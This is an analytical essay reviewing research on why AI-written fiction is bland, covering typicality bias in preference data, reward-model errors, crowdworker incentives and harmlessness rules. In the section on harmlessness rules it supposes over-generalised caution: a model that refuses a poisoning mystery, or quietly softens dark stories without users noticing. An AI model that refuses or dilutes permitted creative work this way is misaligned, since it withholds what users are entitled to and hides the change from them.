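The bias makes training raise the probability ratio of two equally good texts to the power 1 + α/β, when training would otherwise leave that ratio unchanged for any β. At α = 0.5 and β = 0.1, the power is 6. If a story could begin in two equally good ways and the reference model writes one twice as often as the other, the trained model will write it $2^6$, or 64, times as often. The rarer opening's share drops from a third to about 1.5%. Among equally good texts, this is the same as sampling whole texts from the reference model at a temperature of 1/6.

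This could matter a great deal for fiction, because a request for a story has many answers of roughly equal merit, and even a slight preference for the familiar would determine which one is chosen.

### How strong is the bias?

To estimate α, Zhang, Yu and colleagues used HelpSteer, a collection of chatbot answers with separate ratings for correctness and overall helpfulness. They compared 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt that had equal correctness ratings, and found that the answer to which a base model assigned a higher probability tended to be rated more helpful. They estimated α at 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 with GLM 4.5. When they used all 28,283 pairs and adjusted for correctness, the estimates fell to 0.46 and 0.49.

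The example's value of 0.5 can't be compared directly with the estimates, although they are close, because the formula uses the log probability of the whole text and the estimates use the average log probability per token (a word or piece of a word). For stories of 300 tokens, an α of 0.57 on the average equals an α of 0.57/300, or 0.0019, on the total. At β = 0.1, this gives a power of 1.019, so a story that was twice as likely as another is still only about twice as likely.

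The version with averages is more believable than the whole-text formula. Taken literally, the whole-text formula would also make chat models extremely terse, because each added word lowers the probability of the text. If the reference model gave each added word a probability of one in ten, ten more words would lower a story's score by 11.5 points at α = 0.5.

Even that version can have a large effect, because whole texts usually differ in probability by far more than a factor of two. In the HelpSteer pairs, an answer whose average log probability was one standard deviation higher had 1.42 to 1.47 times the odds of getting the higher helpfulness rating. If the reward model copied this bias exactly and training reached its optimum, training at β = 0.1 would raise that factor to the tenth power. The probability of the more typical answer relative to its rival would then be 33 to 47 times what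 it was before training.

It is less clear whether all of this is bias. Correctness is only one part of quality, and a clear, well-organised answer may be both more helpful and more probable than a muddled one with the same facts, in which case the estimate of α would include a reasonable preference for clarity. The problem is worse for fiction, where a correctness rating would be little help in judging which story is better.

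Zhang, Yu and colleagues don't describe HelpSteer, or any of the four other collections they checked, as fiction. Of those four, one contains judgments of summaries, another contains judgments made by GPT-4, and a third mixes human and machine labels. For all four, they only counted how often the preferred answer was also the more probable one. It was in 52% to 62% of pairs, depending on the collection and the base model. They had no separate ratings of correctness for these collections, so better answers may simply have been more probable.

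They also fitted a single α to all the ratings together. An average of 0.57 could mean that every rater has the bias, or that most have a stronger one while a minority prefers unusual text. In the second case, typicality would be another matter of taste where the majority's preference outweighs the minority's when ratings are pooled, so the rival explanation would partly reduce to the averaging explanation it is supposed to replace. Estimating α separately for each rater would show which is true.

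For fiction there is some evidence against a preference for familiar text, since many of the winning Reddit stories that Fein and colleagues read had unexpected twists or wordplay. The conflict may be small, because a twist changes the probability of only a few sentences and barely affects the average over the whole story. Readers could love surprising events and still prefer to read about them in ordinary sentences.

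### Asking for several stories and their probabilities

If training has made one story dominant without erasing the others, a different request might recover them. Zhang, Yu and colleagues propose asking the model for five responses and the probability of each, a method also called Verbalized Sampling. They reason that a collapsed model gives the most typical reply to any request, which is a stock story when it is asked for one story but a varied list when it is asked for a range of them.

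For example, when asked directly to name an American state, a model named California 95% of the time. When Claude 4 Sonnet was asked for a list of states with probabilities, its figures, averaged over ten attempts, were close to how often each state appears in a large collection of training text.

For poems and stories, chat models from 2025, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, wrote 30 continuations of each opening taken from a published work. Diversity is the average distance between the continuations' embeddings, as a percentage, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet graded quality out of 100.

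| Request | Poems, diversity | Poems, quality | Stories, diversity | Stories, quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One at a time | 11.4 | 61.9 | 22.2 | 59.3 |
| Five at once | 18.3 | 61.2 | 29.6 | 56.9 |
| Five with probabilities | 21.9 | 61.0 | 34.7 | 56.5 |
| Five with probabilities, after step-by-step reasoning | 25.8 | 64.7 | 38.2 | 57.4 |

Diversity nearly doubled for poems and rose by more than half for stories, with little loss of quality. But just asking for five at once produced about two-thirds of the gain for poems and three-fifths for stories, and the probabilities added the rest.

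In human ratings, having the model give probabilities increased diversity more than having it write five pieces at once. On a scale from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar), pairs of stories averaged 2.74 when the model wrote one at a time, 2.76 when it wrote five at once and 3.06 when it also gave probabilities. For poems, the averages were 1.90, 2.07 and 2.39. Each average comes from only 30 pairs, all from a single model.

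In the paper's examples, a model asked for a story beginning "Without a goodbye" wrote three times about a woman named Elara who has vanished and left her side of the bed cold. With Verbalized Sampling, it wrote about an email from a friend who is moving to Patagonia, the death of the last star, and a disc jockey who collapses mid-song. The poems changed less. The paper prints four on grief, two from each method, and all four rhyme and mention a chair. The method seems to increase diversity more than it reduces stock style. The experiments did not measure inoffensiveness.

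The success of Verbalized Sampling also does not show that raters' liking for familiar text caused the collapse. The method should work whenever the variety is still in the model, and training at a small β could have hidden that variety without any typicality bias. A test on Tulu 3, an open model family with published versions from each training stage, even suggests that raters' preferences caused the smaller part of the loss. Diversity on the poem task was 45.4% for the base model, 20.8% after supervised fine-tuning and 10.8% after DPO, so roughly 70% of the loss came before preference training. With Verbalized Sampling, diversity stayed at around 30% after both stages.

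Later work has had mixed results. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) leaves Verbalized Sampling out of its main experiments because the method did no better than a plain request for all the answers at once. When asked for up to 100 answers to simple questions, GPT-4o reached 93% coverage with the plain request and 78% with the original Verbalized Sampling prompt. A small Llama model reached 92% and 89%. These questions called for lists of short answers, where stating a probability for each item may be only a distraction.

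The method worked much better for character names. Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, collected 44,782 stories in four languages from 20 models. In one version of their procedure, the model writes a story with placeholders for the names, then proposes five sets of names with probabilities, and the software draws one set. This cut the chance that two characters share a name by 89% on average. Adding a running count of names already used brought the total reduction to 95%, with the chance falling from 7.3% to 0.4%. A list of banned names worked less well because the models began to overuse other names. Names are unusually easy to replace, though, and Mozo Quesada and colleagues leave open whether anything similar would work for plots or style.

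### Length and polish

Besides familiarity, readers might share a preference for length. A longer answer often contains more of what a rater wanted, so the rater has good reason to prefer it. But a reward model is trained only on which text won, and length is much easier to detect than substance. The model can therefore learn to reward length itself, and a language model trained on its scores will then learn to pad. *StoryAlign* (Xia, Peng and colleagues, 2026) lists this verbosity bias among the known faults of reward models.

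Unlike a bonus for familiarity, a bonus for length makes stories longer without favouring any particular long story, so it can produce padded prose without reducing diversity. Length also isn't needed to explain which stories readers like, since Fein and colleagues' reward model predicted Reddit votes well on pairs in which longer stories had no advantage.

Reward models can also favour shorter text. In *Diverse, not Short* (2025), Deshpande, Ghose and colleagues had two small open models write five-sentence stories around three given words, then redraft each to make it less repetitive. Stories with more words tended to score lower on both a standard measure of diversity and ArmoRM, an existing reward model. Because the prompt fixed the number of sentences, the longer stories probably had longer sentences rather than more plot.

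Selecting training examples for diversity can also select for length. When Deshpande and colleagues applied their version of DivPO, which pairs an unusual winner with a typical loser, the winners were on average 50 words shorter than the losers. A model trained on such pairs might learn mainly to be brief, so they kept only pairs whose lengths differed by at most five words. Training on 3,000 of these pairs still made the models' output more diverse, with small gains or losses in quality, so the increase in diversity did not depend on brevity. Because software chose the winners, the experiment doesn't show whether readers prefer long or short stories.

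Polish may matter more than length in explaining the complaint that AI fiction is timid. The readers hired by Chung and colleagues tended to dislike repetition and fragmented sentences, which are common faults in careless writing but which good writers also use on purpose. A reward model that marks them down everywhere will push each story towards smooth, complete sentences, while leaving the chat model free to choose any subject or plot. Ten such stories could be set in ten countries and have embeddings far apart, so measuring the distance between texts wouldn't reveal the lack of risk-taking within each one.

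Similar texts can also be less predictable than varied ones. Khoriaty, Williams-King and Feng (2026), in *I've Seen How This Goes*, examined a test set for which people had written five different continuations of a prompt, then chosen one and paraphrased it five times. The paraphrases were less diverse, as intended, but they tended to repeat dramatic endings, which were less predictable to a base model than the typical continuation in the varied sets.

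Training can favour polished text even when readers have no general preference for it. Suppose a chat model sometimes tells a story backwards and succeeds 40% of the time. A reader prefers the backward story when it works and a plain one when it doesn't. A reward model that could distinguish the successes would score them highly. One that detects only the order of events would score all backward stories lower, because they lose 60% of their comparisons. If the two kinds of story start out equally common, training at β = 0.1 will make plain ones $1.5^{10}$, or about 58, times as likely. The reader is open to backward stories, so this shift comes from the reward model's error.

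### Readers' taste or reward-model error?

To test how well reward models recognise good stories, Xia and colleagues compiled 1,133 prompts, each with one preferred story and three rejected ones. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time. The best existing model, GPT-4o acting as a judge, was right 66.3% of the time. Eight models trained as reward models scored between 14.9% and 49.7%, and four of them did worse than guessing. Random errors are unlikely to produce a score as low as 14.9%, which suggests that the model was rewarding something typical of the rejected stories.

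Readers may share a preference for polish. Xia and colleagues sorted the prompts by the quality that most separated the preferred story from the others. GPT-4o picked the preferred story 73.3% of the time when that quality was fluency and 63.7% when it was creativity. Five of the eight trained reward models were also less accurate on creativity than on fluency, and failing to recognize creativity is the kind of error that makes the backward story lose.

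The test also included stories that people wrote for r/WritingPrompts. Existing reward models did markedly worse when the preferred story was by a person and the rejected ones were by machines. Xia and colleagues conclude that reward models tend to favour machine-written stories, possibly because language models give higher scores to text that resembles their own. If so, training on those scores would reinforce the tendencies chat models already have, whatever readers wanted.

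How far this counts as error depends on whether readers preferred the human stories, which is uncertain. Four language models ranked the machine-written stories. People checked these rankings and ranked the stories themselves only where the models strongly disagreed. When assembling training data for their own reward model, Xia and colleagues assumed that human stories are generally better and checked this on 20 examples. If a similar assumption decided the human winners in the test, the result shows only that reward models' rankings don't match that assumption. Most of the readers hired by Chung and colleagues chose machine-written passages at least as often as human ones, so a reward model that ranks machine prose higher may reflect such readers' taste quite accurately.

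Those readers saw only short passages, though, so they couldn't find out whether smooth prose that is pleasant for a paragraph becomes dull over ten pages. If it does, the reward model would correctly predict which passage readers choose in a brief comparison but not which story they would rather finish.

Xia and colleagues ran a further experiment that relied more directly on people. They trained two reward models on about 100,000 pairs of stories, more than half of them labelled by a language model. Llama 3.1 70B then wrote 16 stories for each of about 100 premises, and annotators ranked them. The new reward models and older ones each selected a story from every set, and the annotators had ranked the new models' choice below the older models' choice in fewer than 30% of comparisons. Better training data can therefore bring a reward model closer to readers' judgments, so some of the older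 models' choices were errors rather than reflections of readers' taste. But the annotators ranked the stories by overall preference, and the ones they liked best may have been the most polished rather than the boldest.

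## Do hurried or cautious crowdworkers choose safer writing than other readers?

A reader who loves savage satire may still choose a gentler story when a company pays her to compare the two. Raters' working conditions could therefore make a chat model's fiction safer than the books raters choose for themselves.

### What the job is like

Many raters find work through online marketplaces such as Amazon Mechanical Turk, where employers post small tasks at a fixed price. In *The Perils of Using Mechanical Turk to Evaluate Open-Ended Text Generation*, Karpinska, Akoury and Iyyer (2021) surveyed 45 papers that had used the site to evaluate stories, puns and similar writing. Thirty-five didn't report workers' pay, and 32 didn't report their qualifications.

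In their own experiments, they paid workers 20 cents to read a story of up to 150 words and rate its grammar, coherence, likability and relevance to the prompt from 1 to 5. English teachers who did the same task took about 70 seconds per human-written story. A worker would earn about $10 an hour at that speed, and $55 an hour at 13 seconds a story, which was one worker's median time. On average, 42% of the ratings came from workers with a median time below 40 seconds.

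Some employers also check workers' answers against one another. In the experiments for *Locally Typical Sampling* (2022), which tested ways of sampling text from a model, workers earned $2 for rating several stories written for one prompt. The researchers described an interesting story as creative, original, dynamic or vivid, and warned that they would reject work from anyone with "unusually low agreement with other annotators". Workers were therefore asked to reward originality but risked rejection if their ratings differed too much from other people's.

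Rejections are probably rare, since Karpinska and colleagues cite an estimate that 95% of workers have had at least 98% of their work approved. But many employers only accept workers with a high approval rate, so workers have reason to avoid even one rejection. These research jobs show only what incentives such work can create, and raters for commercial chat models may have more training and different pay.

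### Hurry and caution have different effects

Whether hurried raters favour safe stories depends on how they choose. In the four-story example with three equal taste groups, suppose 42% of judgments are hurried. If hurried raters choose at random, the gentle tale's win rate falls from 67% to 60% and its lead in score falls from 0.69 to 0.39, so their choices weaken the effect of pooling. If they instead treat a tidy ending as a sign of quality and always pick the gentle tale, it wins 81% of the time and its lead grows to 1.43.

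Fatigue makes fiction blander only if tired raters rely on cues that bland fiction tends to have. Fluent sentences, regular rhyme and a neat ending are plausible cues, because a rater can spot them without following the story. But a polished horror story can have these cues too, so fatigue should encourage a stock style more than it discourages dark themes.

An agreement check gives even an attentive rater a reason to choose the safe story. Suppose the employer compares each answer with that of one other rater, chosen at random, and a horror reader is choosing between the horror story and the gentle tale. She has a one in three chance of matching if she answers honestly, but a two in three chance if she picks the gentle tale because most people will. If half the readers in each taste group guess this way whenever their favourite is paired with the gentle tale, the gentle tale's win rate rises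 to 5/6 and its lead to ln 5, or 1.61. At β = 1, its share of the trained model's output would be 62.5% instead of 40%.

A rater who guesses what other people would like has, in effect, averaged their tastes before the developer sees her answer. A separate reward model for horror readers would then bring back less horror than if those readers had chosen only by their own taste.

The incentive is strongest for readers with rare tastes. When three groups are equal in size, honest readers in each agree with the others equally often, so nobody's agreement rate is unusually low. A lone admirer of experimental monologues among many readers of gentle tales would have an unusually low rate if she answered honestly, so she would gain the most by guessing what the others prefer.

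### What crowdworkers did with stories

The evidence for both mechanisms is indirect, because none of the following experiments compared the same raters when fresh and when tired, or the same task with and without an agreement check.

There is fairly strong evidence that crowdworkers often read carelessly. In *STORIUM* (2020), a project on collaborative storytelling, paid raters barely agreed even about fluency, and their completion times showed that most had not read the context. *COMPASS* (2022) cites an experiment that hid one check question among 11 in a story task, and average workers did about as well on it as random guessing would. Some workers may not be reading at all. *Art or Artifice?* (2023) cites an estimate that 33% to 46% of crowdworkers use language models to do their tasks. If so, some of the judgments that employers pay for may reflect a chat model's taste.

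There is less evidence about what careless raters prefer. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022), a survey of evaluation methods, cites a finding that Mechanical Turk workers tend to judge generated text by its form rather than its content. That fits the fatigue explanation, but an untrained reader with plenty of time might do the same.

Karpinska and colleagues compared how crowdworkers and three English teachers rated stories from r/WritingPrompts and stories by GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model whose output often strayed from the prompt. The table gives average ratings out of 5. The first row shows ranges because they repeated the experiment on three days with different workers.

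| Raters and procedure | Coherence, human | Coherence, GPT-2 | Likability, human | Likability, GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workers, one kind of story only | 3.92–4.11 | 3.82 | 3.37–3.73 | 3.42 |
| Workers, both kinds side by side | 3.83 | 3.39 | 3.48 | 2.99 |
| Teachers, one kind at a time | 4.38 | 3.73 | 3.69 | 2.96 |

Workers who saw only one kind of story liked GPT-2's about as much as the human ones, but others with the same qualifications and no more expertise clearly preferred the human stories when they saw both together. Much of the gap between workers and teachers therefore seems to come from workers not knowing what to compare a story with. The teachers said they needed 10 to 20 stories to settle on a scale, whereas most workers rated only one or two. Reward models usually learn from side-by-side comparisons, so this weakness should matter less for them.

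On one of the three days, excluding workers with a median time below 40 seconds raised the average coherence rating of the human stories from 3.92 to 4.33 but hardly changed their likability, which went from 3.73 to 3.67. Hasty workers seem to have misjudged whether the stories held together, but liked them about as much as slower workers did. This is the closest these experiments come to measuring the effect of hurry, but quick and slow workers may differ in other ways, and the comparison doesn't show whether haste leads workers to prefer mild stories to bold ones.

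Other English teachers showed the same advantage in *Can Large Language Models Be an Alternative to Human Evaluations?* (2023), rating human stories above GPT-2's on everything except grammar. But GPT-2's main fault was incoherence, and a rater who overlooks it isn't necessarily choosing safe writing. Although the teachers liked the human stories more on average, they agreed about the likability of individual stories no more than chance would predict (Krippendorff's α was −0.01 for human stories and −0.07 for GPT-2's). Hiring teachers would give a developer more careful readers, but the developer would still be pooling different tastes.

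### Lay readers and famous poets

Porter and Machery (2024), in *AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry and is rated more favorably*, asked 696 people to rate ten poems, five by well-known poets and five that ChatGPT-3.5 had written in the style of others. The AI poems scored about one point higher for overall quality on a seven-point scale, and every AI poem scored higher than every human one. The largest gap was for rhythm. Originality was the only one of 14 qualities on which the ratings did not differ significantly.

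Porter and Machery suggest that lay readers preferred the AI poems because they were easier to understand. For example, the AI poem in the style of Sylvia Plath was plainly about sadness, while T. S. Eliot's "The Boston Evening Transcript" satirises a newspaper that no longer exists and mentions a seventeenth-century French moralist. In a companion experiment, participants guessed whether poems were written by a human or a machine and could explain their guesses. They used some version of "doesn't make sense" 144 times for human poems and 29 times for AI ones.

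The preference could come from taste, lack of expertise or lack of effort. In the companion experiment, 90% of participants said they read poetry a few times a year or less, so most had little practice with difficult poems. The raters also had little time with each poem. They earned $2, which Porter and Machery give as about $12 an hour, so they spent about ten minutes on the job, or a minute per poem, including 15 questions about each. Someone who would enjoy Eliot after three readings didn't have time for them. A preference for the clear poem that lasted after an hour with both would reflect taste, but the experiment didn't test for this.

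Davis (2024), in *ChatGPT's Poetry is Incompetent and Banal*, disputes lay readers' favorable verdict. Davis is a computer scientist, not a poetry critic, and he knew which poems were AI-written because he was responding to a published experiment that identified them. This may have affected his judgment, since participants in the experiment rated poems about 0.8 points lower when told that AI had written them. His reaction still shows that lay readers can give poems a high average rating while someone who takes more time strongly dislikes them.

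Few of the readers in Chung and colleagues' more recent study favoured human prose either, and they too had only short passages to judge.

### Did raters teach chat models to rhyme?

Early versions of ChatGPT wrote almost nothing but rhymed quatrains, and Gwern conjectures that this was because the raters had little interest in poetry. Anyone who reads English can tell whether a poem rhymes, but judging free verse takes more skill, so such raters would tend to choose the rhyming poem. A reward model trained on their choices would learn to reward rhyme, and the chat model would settle on the rhymes it had memorised.

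In support, he cites an experiment in which GPT models were given 17 poems to imitate by Walt Whitman, who is known for unrhymed verse. Only about a quarter of the resulting poems avoided the usual rhymed or regular style. He also points to early versions of Claude, which seemed to write more varied poetry. Anthropic trained them partly on an AI's judgments, guided by written principles that didn't mention rhyme.

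The poems in Porter and Machery's experiments fit the conjecture. In the full set of 100, 89% of ChatGPT's poems rhymed throughout, compared with 40% of the human ones. But these figures don't show why ChatGPT rhymes so often. Rhyming examples in supervised fine-tuning could have the same effect, and Claude differed from ChatGPT in more than its raters. Gwern also says that most people dislike unrhymed poetry, which would be a matter of taste and would affect well-rested raters too. The part about effort remains a conjecture until researchers test whether raters choose rhyme less often when they have more time.

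### What experts object to

Experts have judged machine-written stories much more harshly. Chakrabarty and colleagues asked eight creative writing experts to propose criteria for a good short story and turned these into 14 yes-or-no tests. Ten other experts applied them to 48 stories, 12 by professional authors and 36 by ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Claude 1.3. The professionals' stories passed 84.7% of the tests on average, compared with 9% for ChatGPT's and 30% for Claude's.

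Part of this result reflects effort. The stories averaged 1,400 words, and the experts couldn't easily skim them because they had to write a reason for every answer. Part of it reflects the criteria, since stories by trained writers have an advantage on tests that trained writers devised. No lay readers applied the same tests, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the gap comes from expertise. The models date from 2023, so the size of the gap is weak evidence about the models of 2026.

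Professional writers also object to predictability when they use chat models as tools. *Fabula* (Mirowski, Wedin and colleagues, 2026) describes a writing app of the same name, which Google DeepMind developed with feedback from 42 expert writers and other people. The paper lists common complaints from earlier research with writers, including clichés, a lack of subtext, and moralistic or predictable endings. When testing revealed a fault such as a clichéd plot, the team changed the software. The app now prompts its language model to list well-known stories to avoid and to plan surprises before it writes a scene.

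These complaints may reflect the writers' purpose as well as their expertise. Someone looking for ideas has little use for the first plot she would have thought of herself, but a reader who wants half an hour's entertainment may not mind it. Experts also differ, and some of the writers rejected the app's assumption that one kind of story structure suits every culture.

### Training on one author, or on experts

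A developer can bypass crowdworkers by fine-tuning a model on a single author's books. Mirowski and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment in which Chakrabarty and others did this for several authors. Judges with graduate-level training in creative writing, who did not know which passages were machine-written, found that the models could write short prose in those authors' styles.

Because the judging was blind, prejudice for or against AI can't explain the result. The result also suggests that chat models can learn styles other than their usual one. But the fine-tuning both gave the model better examples of literary prose and replaced a general-purpose target with one writer's style. Either change could explain the improvement, so the result doesn't show that crowdworkers or averaged tastes had made the original style bland. Mirowski and colleagues add that writers tend to regard imitation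 as a contrived task because they want to find their own voice.

Another option is to keep the reward model and change the raters. *Rewarding Creativity* (Li, Lei and colleagues, 2026) collected professional screenwriters' judgments on more than 4,000 pairs of stories. The resulting reward model agreed with screenwriters on 68% of test pairs. This replaces lay readers' taste with screenwriters', but still pools the screenwriters' preferences into one model.

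Expert labels were also too expensive to supply all the training data, so Li and colleagues added pairs labeled by several chat models. They kept a pair only if every model chose the same story in both presentation orders. This filter removed contested pairs, much as they were removed from the published version of HelpSteer2.

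## How much blandness comes from harmlessness rules?

A rater may also choose the gentler of two stories because her instructions require it. Companies that make chat models have rules against content such as sexual material or help with weapons, and these rules could make fiction milder regardless of what readers like. Because the rules would affect all raters alike, training separately for each taste group would not remove this effect.

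### How rules about requests can reach stories

Harmlessness rules can make writing bland most directly through the guidelines given to raters. *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024) presented a first draft of OpenAI's rules for how models should behave, which OpenAI planned to use as guidelines for the researchers and trainers who work on RLHF. One rule was not to respond with content that is "not safe for work", and a softer default was to encourage kindness and discourage hate. A rater who applied these to fiction would mark down an explicit love scene and perhaps a savage satire. The preference data would show only that the rater chose another story, so the reward model couldn't learn whether the rater disliked the satire or was following a rule.

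Developers can also include refusals in the example answers used for supervised fine-tuning. For instance, they might include a polite refusal of a request for a poison recipe. This trains the model to refuse such requests, but the example also fits a broader rule against any mention of poison. A model that learned the broader rule would have trouble writing a murder mystery about a poisoning.

A company can use an AI judge instead of human raters to compare answers against written principles, as Anthropic did with early versions of Claude. Anthropic says Claude's current constitution, a long statement of the values and behaviour it wants from the model, is a crucial part of training. If a principle favours the less harmful of two answers, an AI judge may apply it to stories too. When neither story is dangerous, the only relevant difference may be that one has a nastier plot, so the judge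 may choose the other.

Through any of these routes, a model that has learned to refuse requests may also learn to soften stories. For example, it might agree to write about a murderer but then have him repent. Users notice refusals, but they can easily miss softening because they see only the finished story, not the darker ones the model might have written.

Training a model to refuse harmful requests might also change its stories, since the opposite training has had effects beyond its examples. In *(Mis)generalization of Helpful-Only Fine-tuning* (2026), researchers used only English examples to train chat models to comply with harmful requests. The models also complied with harmful requests in Chinese, and some occasionally gave alarming answers to harmless questions. The experiments did not include fiction, however.

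### What companies currently allow in fiction

Anthropic's guidelines let operators, the companies that build products on Claude, ask for "depictions of violence in a fiction-writing context". Claude may still hold back if the user appears to be a minor or if the content would incite violence. The guidelines list such requests as a change to Claude's default behaviour, so the default is presumably more restrained. They also describe excessive caution as a real drawback and moralizing as disrespectful.

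OpenAI has moved in the same direction since the first draft of its Model Spec. *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) promised people the freedom to "create with AI without arbitrary restrictions", while keeping safeguards against real harm. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) still described the Model Spec as OpenAI's formal framework for model behaviour.

So neither company appears to want timid fiction, though a model can turn out more cautious than its developer intended. A model that is allowed to write dark endings may also rarely choose them. It may write one in which the retired fisherman drowns if the user asks for it, but still write one in which he survives whenever the user doesn't specify an ending.

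Many unhappy endings contain nothing that harmlessness rules restrict. A story can end with an old man losing his boat and dying alone, without violence, sex or anything dangerous for a reader to copy. Harmlessness rules could explain a shortage of such endings only if training a model to avoid forbidden content also made it avoid sadness in general.

### Can chat models play villains?

Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Too Good to be Bad*, tested whether safety training makes chat models worse at playing dark characters. They took 800 characters from a large collection of fictional scenes, with 200 at each of four moral levels:

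1. moral paragons, such as Jean Valjean in *Les Misérables*
2. flawed but good people
3. egoists, who put their own interests first but aren't necessarily malicious
4. villains, such as the sadistic boy king Joffrey Baratheon in *Game of Thrones*

The prompt cast the model as an expert actor and gave it the character's profile and the scene. A language model then looked for places where the performance contradicted the character's traits, and deducted from 1 to 5 points for each. The score for fidelity to the character was

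$$S=5-0.5D-0.1D_m+0.15T,$$

where $D$ is the total deduction, $D_m$ is the largest single deduction and $T$ is the number of times the character speaks. The last term compensates for the greater number of chances to make a mistake in a long dialogue.

Average fidelity fell from 3.21 for paragons to 3.14 for flawed but good characters, 2.71 for egoists and 2.62 for villains. The total drop of 0.59 is modest, since one extra point of deduction lowers the score by 0.5 or 0.6. Speaking four fewer times also lowers it by 0.6, so if villains had fewer lines than paragons, part of the gap could come from the scoring formula.

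Most of the fall occurs between flawed but good characters and egoists. This counts against a rival explanation, that models were just trained on fewer examples of bad people. Villains made up only 2.6% of the characters in the full collection, but egoists made up 27.5%, slightly more than the paragons' 23.6%. If other fiction has similar proportions, models were trained on plenty of egoists.

Yi and colleagues blame safety training because the traits with the largest penalties conflict with its aims. Negative traits such as cruelty and deceit had an average penalty of 3.41, compared with 3.16 for positive traits. But the penalties for individual traits fit this explanation less well. Among villains, the penalty was 3.33 for cruelty, 3.39 for manipulativeness, 3.51 for ambition and 3.74 for loyalty. Loyalty also had a penalty of 3.43 among paragons, about the same as manipulativeness among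 egoists. No harmlessness rule discourages a model from portraying a loyal friend, so some of these penalties must have another cause.

The ranking of models is also less clear than it first looks. Yi and colleagues point to the Claude models as an example of strong safety training. Claude models ranked first or second on Arena, a leaderboard based on users' votes, but only between 10th and 16th of 18 at playing villains. The two models below them were DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3 Max, which Yi and colleagues don't single out for strong safety training. A model can also rank low because it plays everyone badly, so the fall from heroes to villains is a better measure. These are the figures for seven models without step-by-step reasoning:

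| Model | Paragons | Villains | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 3.23 | 2.48 | 0.75 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 3.15 | 2.43 | 0.72 |
| Qwen3 Max | 3.19 | 2.48 | 0.71 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.20 | 2.56 | 0.64 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 3.32 | 2.71 | 0.61 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.39 | 2.80 | 0.59 |
| GLM-4.5 | 3.15 | 2.69 | 0.46 |

Claude Opus 4.1 had the largest fall by a small margin, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 was in the middle. When the models reasoned first, Sonnet's fall grew to 0.81 and Opus's shrank to 0.67, so the order isn't stable.

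The larger problem is that chat models played villains somewhat less faithfully than heroes, but the experiment can't show whether safety training was the cause. Yi and colleagues tested only finished chat models, which differ in size, data and every other stage of training. They didn't test base models or versions without harmlessness training, and they judged the strength of safety training by reputation.

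A model's score for playing villains may not measure how inoffensive its writing is. In one scene, a manipulative queen tries to talk her way into the tower of a suspicious king. GLM-4.6, the best model at playing villains, wrote a tense battle of wits. Claude Opus 4.1, with reasoning switched on, wrote a more violent scene, a shouting match with insults, shoving and threats, and lost twice as many points. Yi and colleagues suggest that safety training discourages deceit more than open aggression. Subtle scheming is also harder to write, because the writer has to keep track of what each character knows and is hiding.

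### Why do machine-written plots end well?

Models write a villain when a user asks for one, so their plots are more revealing when the prompt leaves the ending open. In *Are Large Language Models Capable of Generating Human-Level Narratives?*, Tian, Huang and colleagues (2024) collected Wikipedia synopses of 819 lesser-known films and had GPT-4 write a plot for each from a disguised title, the opening situation and the genre. Trained annotators then sorted 440 of the human and machine plots by how the main character's fortunes changed.

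| Course of the main character's fortunes | Human plots | GPT-4 plots |
|---|---|---|
| Gradual fall | 14.6% | 1.3% |
| Fall, rise, then a final fall | 9.3% | 1.7% |
| Gradual rise | 4.4% | 13.0% |

The most common human plot was a crisis followed by recovery, and GPT-4 wrote that plot more than half the time. Exaggerating what people already write most often could explain this, but not the whole table. Films contained over three times as many gradual falls as gradual rises, so a model that only exaggerated human habits would have made rises even rarer. But GPT-4 wrote ten rises for every fall. Unless its base model already wrote much happier plots than these films have, some later stage of training must have favoured happy outcomes.

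Tian and colleagues suggest RLHF as one possible explanation, which leaves open whether raters were following a rule or just like happy endings. A weak preference would be enough to produce the shift. The odds of a gradual rise against a gradual fall were 0.3 in the films and 10 in GPT-4's plots, about 33 times higher. If the reference model wrote plots in the same proportions as the films and training reached its optimum at β = 0.1, a rise would need to score only 0.1 × ln 33, or 0.35 points, more than a fall. Raters would produce that lead by choosing the happier plot in 59% of comparisons. They would also produce it if about 17% of them always chose the happier plot because of their guidelines and the others split evenly, so we can't infer from the size of the shift whether rules or taste caused it.

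Recovery plots are popular among human writers, which is some evidence that people like happy endings without being told to. But the Reddit voters in Fein and colleagues' study chose some very dark stories. A direct test would be to have raters with no harmlessness instructions choose between a happy and an unhappy ending to the same story.

Other comparisons also find that machine-written stories are more positive, but they don't isolate the cause either. For *The GPT-WritingPrompts Dataset*, Huang, Vishnubhotla and Rudzicz (2024) had GPT-3.5 write about 206,000 stories for prompts from r/WritingPrompts. The words describing the model's main characters were on average more positive than those in people's stories for the same prompts. The instructions presented the model as someone who wanted Reddit users to "like and upvote your story". This wording probably did little to encourage crowd-pleasing,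 since the researchers saw no obvious difference in style across 100 prompts when they presented the model as an award-winning author instead.

*Evaluating LLM Story Generation through Large-scale Network Analysis of Social Structures* (Nonaka and Perry, 2025) compared the relationships between characters in about 1,000 science-fiction stories by four OpenAI and Google models with those in 168 human-written stories from Project Gutenberg, an archive of mostly out-of-copyright books. A program divided each story into short passages and linked any characters who appeared in the same passage. It counted a link as positive or negative depending on the overall tone of the passages the two characters shared. About 47% of links were positive in the human stories, and the share for the models ranged from 62% (GPT-4o mini) to 83% (GPT-4o).

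The measure describes the tone of a passage more than the relationship itself. Two loyal friends who spend a story running from a monster would have a negative link. The human stories are also older than the models' and survived long enough to be archived. There is a gap between GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini even though both come from OpenAI and presumably had much the same harmlessness rules. If so, something other than the rules must account for a good part of GPT-4o's cheerfulness.

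*CASPER in the Machine* (Brei, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) compared 200 recent stories from a Reddit forum with 4,400 by eight models, most of them small or a few years old. A language model classified the main characters. Most characters in the human stories had some important question left open at the end, while most in the machine stories had a clear resolution. The models' characters were also more likely to change during the story and to stand for an idea. Brei and colleagues suspect that this reflects a tendency to teach moral lessons, and conclude that models "play it safe" by tying up loose ends. But harmlessness rules probably don't explain the difference in endings, because a sad ending can resolve a story as completely as a happy one, and an unresolved ending harms nobody.

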